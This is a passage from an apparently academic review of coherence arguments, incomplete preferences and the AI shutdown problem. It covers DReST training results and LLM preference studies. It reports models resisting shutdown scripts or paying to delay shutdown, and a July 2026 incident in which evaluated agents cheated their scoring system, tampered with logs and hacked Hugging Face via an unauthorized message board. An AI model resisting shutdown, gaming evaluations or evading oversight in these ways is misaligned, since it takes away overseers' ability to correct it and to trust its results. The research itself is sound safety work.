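The main problem is that the loss comes from how John and David trade, which is to refuse every swap they don't jointly prefer, whatever offers are likely to come later. The planner with the park doesn't trade this way, and neither does Petersen's agent, which compares whole plans. In reply to Wentworth, Petersen said his results show that no commitment would predictably make his agent better off by its own standards.

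Unusually, the contract never replaces a topping with one that the pair prefers. In a quarter of cases they get anchovy instead of mushroom, and in another quarter pepperoni instead of anchovy. The contract helps only by improving their overall chances. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that rational agents with incomplete preferences must prefer a gamble that offers better outcomes with the same probabilities, even if it might not give them a better outcome in any particular case. An agent that follows this principle would choose the contract's pattern of trades from the start, without changing its preferences.

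Wentworth and Lorell are still right that, in this situation, such an agent would trade mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni, just as if it preferred pepperoni to anchovy and anchovy to mushroom.

### Acting as if preferences were complete

This leads to a different objection, that an agent can keep its gaps only in name. dxu, a LessWrong commenter, argued that an agent that takes account of the options it has refused shows most of the behavior of an expected-utility maximizer. dxu asked for an example of an agent that avoids a money pump without changing its preferences, and that we couldn't describe equally well as having changed them.

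Thornley answered with a series of trades that his policy allows but complete preferences don't. In the park example, the planner swaps the pond (3, 1) for the playground (1, 3), swaps back, and then refuses to give up the pond for an improved playground that scores (2, 4). She never chooses anything worse than an option she has turned down. If her preferences were complete and transitive, the first two swaps would show that she was indifferent between the pond and the original playground, so she would have to prefer the improved playground to the pond.

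Petersen considers whether gaps in an agent's preferences might close over a long series of choices, which he calls trammelling. He argues that this doesn't happen if the agent knows what choices lie ahead. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, we can predict that it will end up there. But it chose the direction arbitrarily, so its walk doesn't show that it prefers hay.

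Wentworth thought this missed what matters for safety. Suppose an AI system has no preference between a plan in which its operators press its shutdown button and one in which they don't. If it picks a plan arbitrarily and then does everything it can to carry it out, it may stop its operators from pressing the button. The operators need a system that keeps refusing to use resources to influence the button in either direction, so a preferential gap that affects only its first choice would do them little good.

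Petersen agreed that his rule doesn't guarantee this. Thornley's shutdown proposal adds further conditions on how the agent deals with probabilities, and Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent meeting them all would behave.

He does have a partial guarantee for agents that come across options they had never considered. Suppose an agent's options fall into classes, so that it can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. If there are no chance events, the agent will always choose arbitrarily between at least as many options as there are classes, however many new options appear.

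The planner doesn't meet this condition. She prefers both the pond and the playground to a bare lawn that scores (0, 0), which would put all three in one class, but she can't compare the pond with the playground. An agent does meet the condition if it ranks all the ways of working for one hour, and all the ways of working for two hours, but never compares a one-hour option with a two-hour option. Thornley's proposal for shutdown uses preferences much like these.

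### Incomplete preferences and the off switch

Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This is hard to achieve if the agent's preferences are complete. A useful agent has to prefer some results of its work to others, such as a good report to a poor one. If it is indifferent between shutting down and writing a poor report, it prefers writing a good report to shutting down, so it has a reason to resist shutdown when it expects to write a good one. If it is indifferent between shutting down and writing a good report, it prefers shutting down to writing a poor one, and may try to get someone to press the button. An agent with preferential gaps can prefer the good report to the poor one while having no preference between shutting down and writing either report.

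Thornley has proved a more general version of the problem. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026), the theorem covers agents that can leave a shutdown button alone or make someone more or less likely to press it. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause it. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself. Thorstad points out that some natural solutions reject this assumption instead of Completeness.

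In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would accept being shut down. Thornley thinks they failed because they considered only agents with complete preferences, which they believed coherence arguments required.

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences. A trajectory is everything an agent does and brings about until it shuts down. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). He defines preferences by behavior, so an agent that prefers one of two trajectories always picks the one it prefers, and an agent without a preference sometimes picks each.

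But POST concerns only choices between certain outcomes, while a real system can usually only change the probability that it will shut down at a given time. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule for gambles, called Neutrality+. When two gambles X and Y could lead to the same trajectory lengths l₁, …, lₙ, the agent picks X if

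u(X | l₁) + … + u(X | lₙ) > u(Y | l₁) + … + u(Y | lₙ),

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if the trajectory has length l. The probabilities of the different lengths don't appear in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by changing them.

Suppose an AI system is writing a speech for a mayor. It has a 60% chance of shutting down early, with a speech that scores 4 out of 10, and a 40% chance of shutting down late, with a speech that scores 9. It can spend some time reducing the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but the scores then fall to 3 and 8.

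| | Leave shutdown alone | Delay shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 0.6 · 4 + 0.4 · 9 = 6.0 | 0.3 · 3 + 0.7 · 8 = 6.5 |
| Sum used by Neutrality+ | 4 + 9 = 13 | 3 + 8 = 11 |

A system that maximizes its expected score interferes with its shutdown, and a system that follows Neutrality+ doesn't.

This also answers part of Wentworth's worry about trammelling. He modeled Thornley's agent as a committee in which one member always wants the button pressed and another always wants it left alone. These members could make deals about when to interfere with the button, just as John and David made a deal about toppings. Under Neutrality+, a deal that only changed the probability of shutdown would leave the sum the same, so the agent would have no reason to make it. It is still unclear whether training can produce a capable system that satisfies the condition and keeps satisfying it.

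### Rewarding variety

Thornley and his colleagues use a reward function called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories) to train agents to satisfy POST. The agent faces the same task many times in a row, and earns less if it keeps choosing the same trajectory length. It can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can vary them only by choosing at random.

In the experiments, small simulated agents collect coins on a grid. On the i-th attempt, a coin of value c earns

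r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the highest coin value it could collect at this length.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one on its first attempt. If it chooses the short one again, the first part of the formula is 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95. If it switches to the long one, the first part is 0.9^(−0.5), or about 1.05. Dividing by m makes the best short trajectory earn as much as the best long one, even if the long one yields more valuable coins. The agent maximizes its total reward by choosing each length equally often and collecting everything it can each time.

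Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, using very simple agents that each learned to navigate a single grid. The agents learned to choose randomly between lengths and to collect coins effectively at each length. Thornley and colleagues published the results in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in December 2025. They left open whether the method would work in unfamiliar settings or for neural networks.

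In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested both. They used two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, then tested the networks on 200 others with new designs. In one example, the agent shuts down after two moves unless it steps on a button that gives it a third move. It can collect a coin worth 2 without stepping on the button or a coin worth 4 by stepping on it.

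The June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* added tests on two language models with about eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training set had 2,048 prompts. Each described a task and offered a better and a worse result at both a shorter and a longer length. The test used 500 prompts about other kinds of tasks.

| System | Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
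|---|---|---|---|
| PPO agent | Ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO agent | DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C agent | Ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C agent | DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |
| Qwen | Before DReST | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| Qwen | After DReST | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Llama | Before DReST | 0.709 | 0.944 |
| Llama | After DReST | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Neutrality measures how randomly an agent chooses between trajectory lengths. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and 1 if it picks each half the time. The trained agents chose randomly even though the longer trajectory usually offered a better result, by an amount that varied between tasks. Improving one option doesn't settle their choice, so they pass the test that separates a gap from indifference. Agents trained with an ordinary reward had no such gaps, so developers who want agents with incomplete preferences about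 shutdown will probably have to train them that way.

Usefulness measures how much of the available value the system collects at the length it has chosen. Cullen and colleagues hadn't expected DReST to improve it on the test grids, and suggest that the randomness keeps agents from fitting the training grids too closely. On the training grids, ordinary agents were more useful. The measure also favors DReST because it doesn't count the value an agent loses by choosing a length with less available. In the example with two coins, an agent with perfect scores collects an average of 3 per attempt, because it takes the coin worth 2 half the time. An agent that always presses the button collects 4.

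### Paying to avoid shutdown

A system that chooses randomly between lengths may still resist shutdown, so Cullen and colleagues also tested whether models would give something up to influence it. In a first attempt, they gave a smaller Llama model 100 prompts in which it could raise its expected reward by influencing a human overseer. The model chose to do so 91% of the time after ordinary training and 47% of the time after DReST.

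The June version used 500 prompts like the one about the mayor's speech. In all of them, delaying shutdown raises the expected score but lowers the score at each length. The models' DReST training had included no gambles.

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the likelier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before DReST | 0.620 | 0.594 |
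| Qwen after DReST | 0.297 | 0.006 |
| Llama before DReST | 0.418 | 0.530 |
| Llama after DReST | 0.227 | 0.000 |

The models applied something like Neutrality to a kind of choice they hadn't trained on, as Thornley had predicted. If DReST had only made them more random, these averages would have moved toward 0.5.

But Neutrality requires that an agent never give anything up to influence its shutdown, and both models still assigned that choice a substantial probability. A model that interfered 22.7% of the time, independently each time, would have a more than 90% chance of interfering at least once in ten opportunities. A model that always picked its most likely answer would do much better. The prompts also give every option and probability, while a deployed system would have to detect on its own that an action affected its shutdown.

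The researchers intend POST as a safeguard for systems whose other goals have turned out wrong, so it would be of little use if training a system to satisfy POST were as hard as giving it the right goals. Thornley expects it to be easier, because whether an action counts as manipulating shutdown depends on what people want, while a rule against giving something up to change the length of a trajectory can be stated without referring to human preferences. Developers can also easily observe how long a trajectory lasts, so they can reward the right behavior accurately. Nobody has compared how well the two kinds of training hold up in unfamiliar situations.

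Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and that we need better evidence of resistance to shutdown before deciding whether to accept that loss. He discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three of thirteen models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided a shutdown script between 88% and 95% of the time while working through a list of math problems. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to let the shutdown happen.

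Those results suggest that clear instructions are often enough for current models and cost much less than training the models to be neutral about shutdown. But instructions work only if a system is disposed to follow them. Thornley's proposal is for systems that aren't, so its value depends on how likely developers are to build such a system by accident.

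## Coherence and goal-directedness measured in language models

Cullen and colleagues trained language models to have gaps in their preferences about shutdown. Other researchers have tested how coherent models are without such training. Their results offer a check on Grace's prediction that AI systems with preferences will face pressure to become more coherent. But the tests measure three different things: whether a model's stated preferences fit together, whether it acts the same way each time it gets the same task, and whether it uses its abilities to reach a goal.

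A system can have any one of these properties without the others. A program that answers questions by consulting a fixed ranking of outcomes has coherent stated preferences, even if it never does anything else. The twitching robot acts with perfect consistency but has no goal. A chess player might contradict herself about which openings she likes, play a different one every day, and still always try to win.

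### Choosing between two outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. The outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models had to answer "A" or "B". Because their answers varied, the researchers usually asked each question ten times with the two outcomes in each order.

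They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. They assumed that each outcome's utility varies at random around an average. If outcome x has an average utility of μ(x) and a variance of σ²(x), the probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and large positive numbers into nearly 100%. For example, if the averages are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model picks the better outcome about 84% of the time. The more accurately the formula predicts answers that the researchers held back, the closer the model's preferences are to a single ranking.

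By this measure, models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had more coherent preferences. They also had fewer cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing at random between each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested gambles, which matter more for expected utility theory. As models became more capable, the value they placed on a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes, weighted by probability. The same trend appeared when the question didn't state the probabilities. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election roughly matched the average utility of individual Democratic candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

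These results agree with Grace's prediction, but they don't show that the pressure she described caused the trend. In her account, incoherent agents change because they lose things they value, but no model lost anything by giving circular answers here. More capable models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. A model can learn much of its ranking from what people write about asteroids and kayaks. A weaker model may also look incoherent because it misunderstands some of the questions.

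It is also unclear whose preferences the answers express. When the researchers had a model answer as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those as Donald Trump. The same network can therefore produce very different rankings, depending on the character it is prompted to play. The utilities measured without such a prompt may belong to the model's usual character as a helpful assistant.

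### Order, wording and reasoning

One critic found that GPT-4o-mini strongly favored the option in one position on every question the critic tried by hand. For one question, reversing the order of the options gave the model a 99.999% chance of choosing to save a life. The critic suggested treating "being in the favored position" as a separate outcome and estimating its utility, which would probably be worth many dollars or lives.

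Mazeika and colleagues argue that models choose by position when they are indifferent between the options. When they asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, and the utilities then predict the model's other choices much better.

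They also translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels on the options, and placed the questions inside long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. This is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable, but it is compatible with the critic's finding. A ranking that runs from asteroid strikes to large gifts can stay much the same even if many of the closer comparisons depend on the order of the options.

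Changes of meaning are harder to dismiss than typing errors. The critic also reworded the question to make clear that the outcome in A would rule out the one in B, and concluded that the models may not have a single utility function across contexts. One of the researchers replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, so the utilities needn't match. That is a fair defense of this experiment, but if every change of wording creates new outcomes, no pair of answers can show that a model is inconsistent, which is the problem Gustafsson faced with the pizza customer.

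In the best-known result from *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o's answers implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. According to *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, an online discussion of such results, Mazeika later said that letting models reason before answering brought these exchange rates much closer to one. A model might therefore have one coherent set of preferences when it answers immediately and a different set when it reasons first. Predicting its behavior would then require knowing which set it will act on.

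Researchers have found similar problems with related tests. Khan (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, warns that surveys of models' cultural values often lack systematic checks of whether the answers reflect the model or the survey's design. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines models that turn a person's description of what they want into numerical scores, and concludes that no single stable utility function, measured in dollars, could produce the average scores. These scores represent someone else's preferences, so they aren't direct evidence about the model's own.

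### What a forced choice hides

Interpreting "always A" as indifference is also a problem because the model might instead have a preferential gap between $3,000 and a car, which would violate Completeness. We can't tell which it has from a single choice, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" has to pick arbitrarily in either case.

A small improvement to one option can help show whether GPT-4o is indifferent between two options or has a gap in its preferences. If it prefers $3,100 to $3,000 but still answers "A" in both orders when it compares $3,100 with the car, it has a gap. Its choices involving $1,000 and $10,000 don't show which is true, because an agent with a gap could also prefer the car to $1,000 and $10,000 to the car. Such an agent would resemble Grace's creature, which had a range of acceptable prices for a red ball instead of a single price.

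Mazeika and colleagues say that an agent might have preferential gaps, which are pairs of outcomes it fails to decide between, but their questions don't let a model leave a pair undecided. They measure Completeness by how confidently a model chooses, and find that larger models are more confident. Confidence is a poor substitute for the axiom, because an agent that was indifferent between all 500 outcomes would satisfy Completeness and still get the lowest possible score. An agent with gaps would get a high score if it always filled them by the same arbitrary rule, such as choosing the outcome that came first alphabetically.

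A good fit between the formula and the answers doesn't rule out gaps either. Suppose a model chooses as the city planner would. It always prefers the large pond to the smaller one, but picks at random between either pond and the playground. We can give the large pond an average utility of 1, the smaller pond 0 and the playground 0.5, with standard deviations of 0.3 for the ponds and 5 for the playground. The formula then predicts these choices:

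| Choice | What the model does | What the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Large pond over smaller pond | 100% | 99% |
| Large pond over playground | 50% | 54% |
| Smaller pond over playground | 50% | 46% |

In the formula, the gap counts as uncertainty about how good the playground is. The formula would fit less well if there were many gaps of different kinds, but a few could easily go unnoticed.

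In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing. Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of the answers were neutral. Forced choices had therefore produced preferences that many of the models didn't express when they could answer neutrally.

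A neutral answer doesn't prove that a model's preferences have a gap. "Equal Preference" sounds like indifference. Whether privacy matters more than truthfulness depends on the case, so an agent with complete preferences over fully described situations could sensibly answer "Depends" when asked about the values in the abstract.

The researchers also compared each model's ranking of 16 values with its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to choose an option every time. It rose to about 0.7 when they allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions and left those answers out of the ranking. When they also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below because few definite choices remained.

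The apparent effect of capability also depends on whether models can give neutral answers. Among 16 models with scores on a general capability index, more capable models matched their stated values more closely only when they could answer neutrally in the abstract questions but not in the dilemmas. The correlation with capability was 0.58 in that version, −0.2 when models could not answer neutrally in either part, and −0.04 when they could in both.

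Other researchers are building tests that handle such answers more carefully. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines several standard economic choice tests and allows for occasional random answers, so that a slip doesn't count as a preference. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes testing models directly against axioms of rational choice, which needs no answer key and lets researchers generate as many questions as they like. It warns that a model could satisfy all the axioms of expected utility theory and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function.

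### Whether preferred outcomes motivate a model

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models use their utilities when they answer freely. For example, they asked models which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, and smaller models did so less often. But naming a painting is still stating a preference, so this doesn't show that a model would work to get what it prefers.

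In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, in four areas, including government policies and lives saved in different countries. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, which confirms that the stated preferences were coherent.

The models then wrote essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of other language models judged the two entries without seeing the promises.

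| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", or "a skilled essayist" (and similarly for other tasks) | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, or no cause | 40.5% |

The first result covers 8,400 pairs of entries and is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell when they did. The last makes it unlikely that the models ignored the sponsor's promises. However, the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so a trained aversion might explain that result.

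The experiment gives a good reason not to treat a model's coherent set of answers as a list of the things it will work for. It doesn't show that these models have no goals, since a model that aimed to write a good essay would do so whatever the sponsor promised. It also doesn't rule out that a model would act on its ranking if it could bring about the outcomes itself.

### Errors that vary from run to run

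Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured coherence in actions instead of preferences. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how much its results differ from run to run. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake and 1 for a model whose mistakes cancel out on average.

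Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10, and that a model which gives two different answers gives each of them half the time:

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 7 and 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 and 16 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0.5 |
| 9 and 13 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers applied the same idea to the probabilities that a model assigns to the answers.

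Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the trend, so they also compared runs on the same question. Errors were still more incoherent in runs with more reasoning than usual, although accuracy was about the same.

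Long reasoning may be a symptom of incoherence rather than its cause. Telling models to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. A model might produce unusually long reasoning in the runs where its reasoning has gone wrong.

The effect of model size was mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than how to reach it reliably.

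Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements are stronger evidence for accident-like failures than against the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

One difficulty is that error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise even when a model becomes more reliable in every ordinary sense. If a model improves from the third row of the table to the fourth, its variance falls by more than half, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8 because its bias falls even faster. The ratio indicates what kind of mistake to expect when a model fails, not how erratic the model is.

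The tasks also reveal little about goals. A student who always gives the same wrong answer in chemistry has a misconception, not a hidden aim, and one who guesses differently each time may still want very much to pass. The researchers point out that bias is meaningful only where there is a correct result, and that they saw no meaningful mismatch between what their tasks rewarded and what people wanted. Where there is such a mismatch, which is the case that worries people who fear misaligned goals, they expect bias to dominate as models improve.

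The measure also compares separate runs, while an agent pursues a goal within one run. If a model chose one of two harmful plans at random and carried it out competently, its results would have high variance, but each run would be a determined attempt to do harm. One participant in an online discussion of coherence argued that any process that completes a long and complicated task has to keep its actions aimed at the result. On this view, a model could behave inconsistently across runs and still pursue a goal consistently within each run that completes such a task.

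Error-incoherence is also different from incoherence as the theorems define it. An agent that is indifferent between two options can choose differently every day without violating an axiom, and the models trained with DReST choose randomly by design. A model that repeated the same losing series of trades in every run would have an error-incoherence of 0.

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to doubt that models will become optimizers. They argue that only a tiny share of the ways a complex system could change over time consists of steps toward a fixed objective, so developers would have to work hard to produce such a system. This is a fair reply to the view that intelligence alone produces goals. But developers do work hard to make models finish long tasks, and training does not pick at random from all possible systems.

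### Effort toward a given goal

Everyday talk of having a goal includes making an effort to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. Shah is one of the authors. Their definition separates effort from skill:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

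A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if that isn't very well, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements have random errors of around 10%. Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 centimeters tall, so that towers built from random pairs average 16 centimeters. If the model's skill at measuring would let it reach an average of 17.5, but its towers average only 16.9, its goal-directedness is (16.9 − 16)/(17.5 − 16), or 0.6.

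To find out what a model could do, the researchers first gave it the parts of the task separately, such as estimating the height of a single block. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had separately. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four main tasks, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks.

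Most models performed worse than their abilities allowed. All the models took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and started building anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but models still fell short of their abilities.

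The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and mostly also on a test of whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model, at least on tasks with blocks. Poor planning skills could also make a model do badly on the whole task, but the researchers found that the models nearly always knew how to approach it.

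The study covers only goals given in the prompt. A model that takes too few measurements may be following a preference for short answers that it acquired in training, which would be a competing goal rather than a lack of goals. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers left out models trained to reason at length because these often invented the results of their own actions.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds tests of how an agent behaves when its surroundings change. The agent's behavior was robust when the researchers altered the environment without making the task harder, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first. But irrelevant features that looked like goals affected it. The researchers also looked for information about the goal in the agent's internal activity. This method could eventually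 help distinguish a system that represents a goal from one that has only learned a useful routine.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation pursued an outcome far more persistently than the block-stacking models had. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face over several days, using an unauthorized shared message board. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. OpenAI published its own findings the same day as METR's report, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

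Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work in a separate environment, were involved between July 7 and 13. Within four hours, they found a way to cheat on every task in the evaluation. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

This incident is strong evidence that trained systems can pursue an outcome despite obstacles, over many steps and with the help of other agents. Random mistakes would not have kept returning to the scoring system. The incident also fits the exception that Hägele and colleagues made to their prediction, since the evaluation rewarded a passing score but its designers wanted honest solutions.

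This behavior is weaker evidence about what the agents wanted. The evaluation gave them a target, and they may have had no goals that would persist after it ended. An agent that cares about its score and an agent that has learned to attack any scoring system it meets would behave the same way in this evaluation. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change the situation, for instance by offering a high score for leaving the scoring system alone.

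The break-in can't confirm or refute Thornley's claim, made as EJT, that no coherence theorems exist, because that claim is about what mathematicians have proved. The agents' persistence also doesn't show that they satisfied the axioms, because an agent that prefers a passing score to a failing one will work for the pass even if it has preferential gaps among many other outcomes.

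## What the case for AI risk took from the theorems

Several of the best-known arguments for AI risk don't depend on the coherence theorems, because they assume that an agent already has a goal and are only about what it will do. Other arguments do rely on coherence, though often less than their readers thought.

### Bostrom's final goals

Bostrom (2012) gives the standard statement of instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will*. He claims that certain subgoals would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A final goal is something the agent values for its own sake. It can be almost anything, and his examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi.

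His arguments for self-preservation and for keeping one's goals are much like Omohundro's, and they also begin with a final goal. For self-preservation, he assumes that this goal extends some way into the future. He allows that an agent might sometimes change its goals, for example by adopting a new one so that others will trust its promises, or by dropping part of one that takes up more memory than it is worth. None of this requires the agent to be able to rank all its options.

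Bostrom accepts that a clever bookmaker can exploit an agent with incoherent beliefs by using a Dutch book, but denies that this gives agents a strong general reason to remove every inconsistency. An agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, has little to lose by staying inconsistent, and it saves the effort of fixing its beliefs. Bales later made a similar objection to step 2 of the coherence argument about preferences.

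Expected utility comes up in a footnote about an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Even with this harmless-sounding goal, an expected-utility maximizer could keep checking that it had really made 32, and keep acquiring resources for more checks. Suppose it is 99% sure after one check, 99.9% sure after two and 99.99% sure after three. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent continues unless it has something better to do. An agent content with 99% would stop, so the example depends on how the agent makes decisions. But it doesn't need all four VNM axioms. The agent only has to prefer a higher chance of success when nothing else it cares about is at stake, and an agent with preferential gaps can do that too.

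*Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) uses expected utility to describe the problem facing a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. The programmer needs a utility function that values possible worlds in proportion to the happiness they contain. But programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, and defining it using other human concepts doesn't help until those are defined in terms a computer can process. Even if the AI had incomplete preferences, the programmer would still have to specify what happiness is.

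In another chapter, he asks whether a superintelligent AI with an overwhelming advantage would seize power where people might hold back. Few people would bet everything they own on a fifty-fifty chance of doubling it. People also follow rules that don't maximize anything, such as settling for a result that is good enough. He says an AI need not share either trait. Someone relying on the coherence argument could have gone further and said that an advanced AI won't follow non-maximizing rules. But the theorems don't determine how it would bet, because an expected-utility maximizer that values each extra dollar less than the last would also refuse the double-or-nothing bet.

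Bostrom still needs a reason to think that advanced AI will have final goals. In his 2012 paper, he suggests that the goals could come from the designers or, if the AI is a copy of a human brain, from the person it copies. One reader of *Superintelligence* objected that a program could find good actions for whatever limited problem someone gave it, without having a utility function over states of the universe. The reader thought it would still be dangerous, since anyone could ask it to optimize the universe.

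If the coherence argument fails, Bostrom loses very little, because he hadn't used a theorem to show that AI would have long-term goals.

### Two readings of Yudkowsky

Readers disagree about what Yudkowsky took from the theorems. On one reading, he uses them to argue that any sufficiently intelligent system must maximize expected utility and so must have goals. Shah thought that *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* and one of Yudkowsky's talks seemed to make this claim. On the other reading, Yudkowsky starts with an agent that has goals and asks what mathematics describes it. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy defended this reading in a review of Shah's post.

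The text mostly supports Kosoy. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could know that an advanced AI would reason in probabilities, which concerns how it thinks, not whether it wants anything. The people in his examples already have goals. Robert wants to save lives, and Alice wants fruit. Yudkowsky even allows someone to prefer some apples to others, as long as her trades fit her stated preferences.

But the first reading was an easy mistake. One researcher who defended Yudkowsky on this point realized, when he reread the Arbital pages, that he had once taken them to prove more about AI risk than they do. In his reconstruction, we first use other facts about an advanced AI, such as its usefulness for certain tasks and its ability to overcome many kinds of obstacle, to narrow down what it might be aiming at. Coherence arguments justify describing it with probabilities and utilities only after that step.

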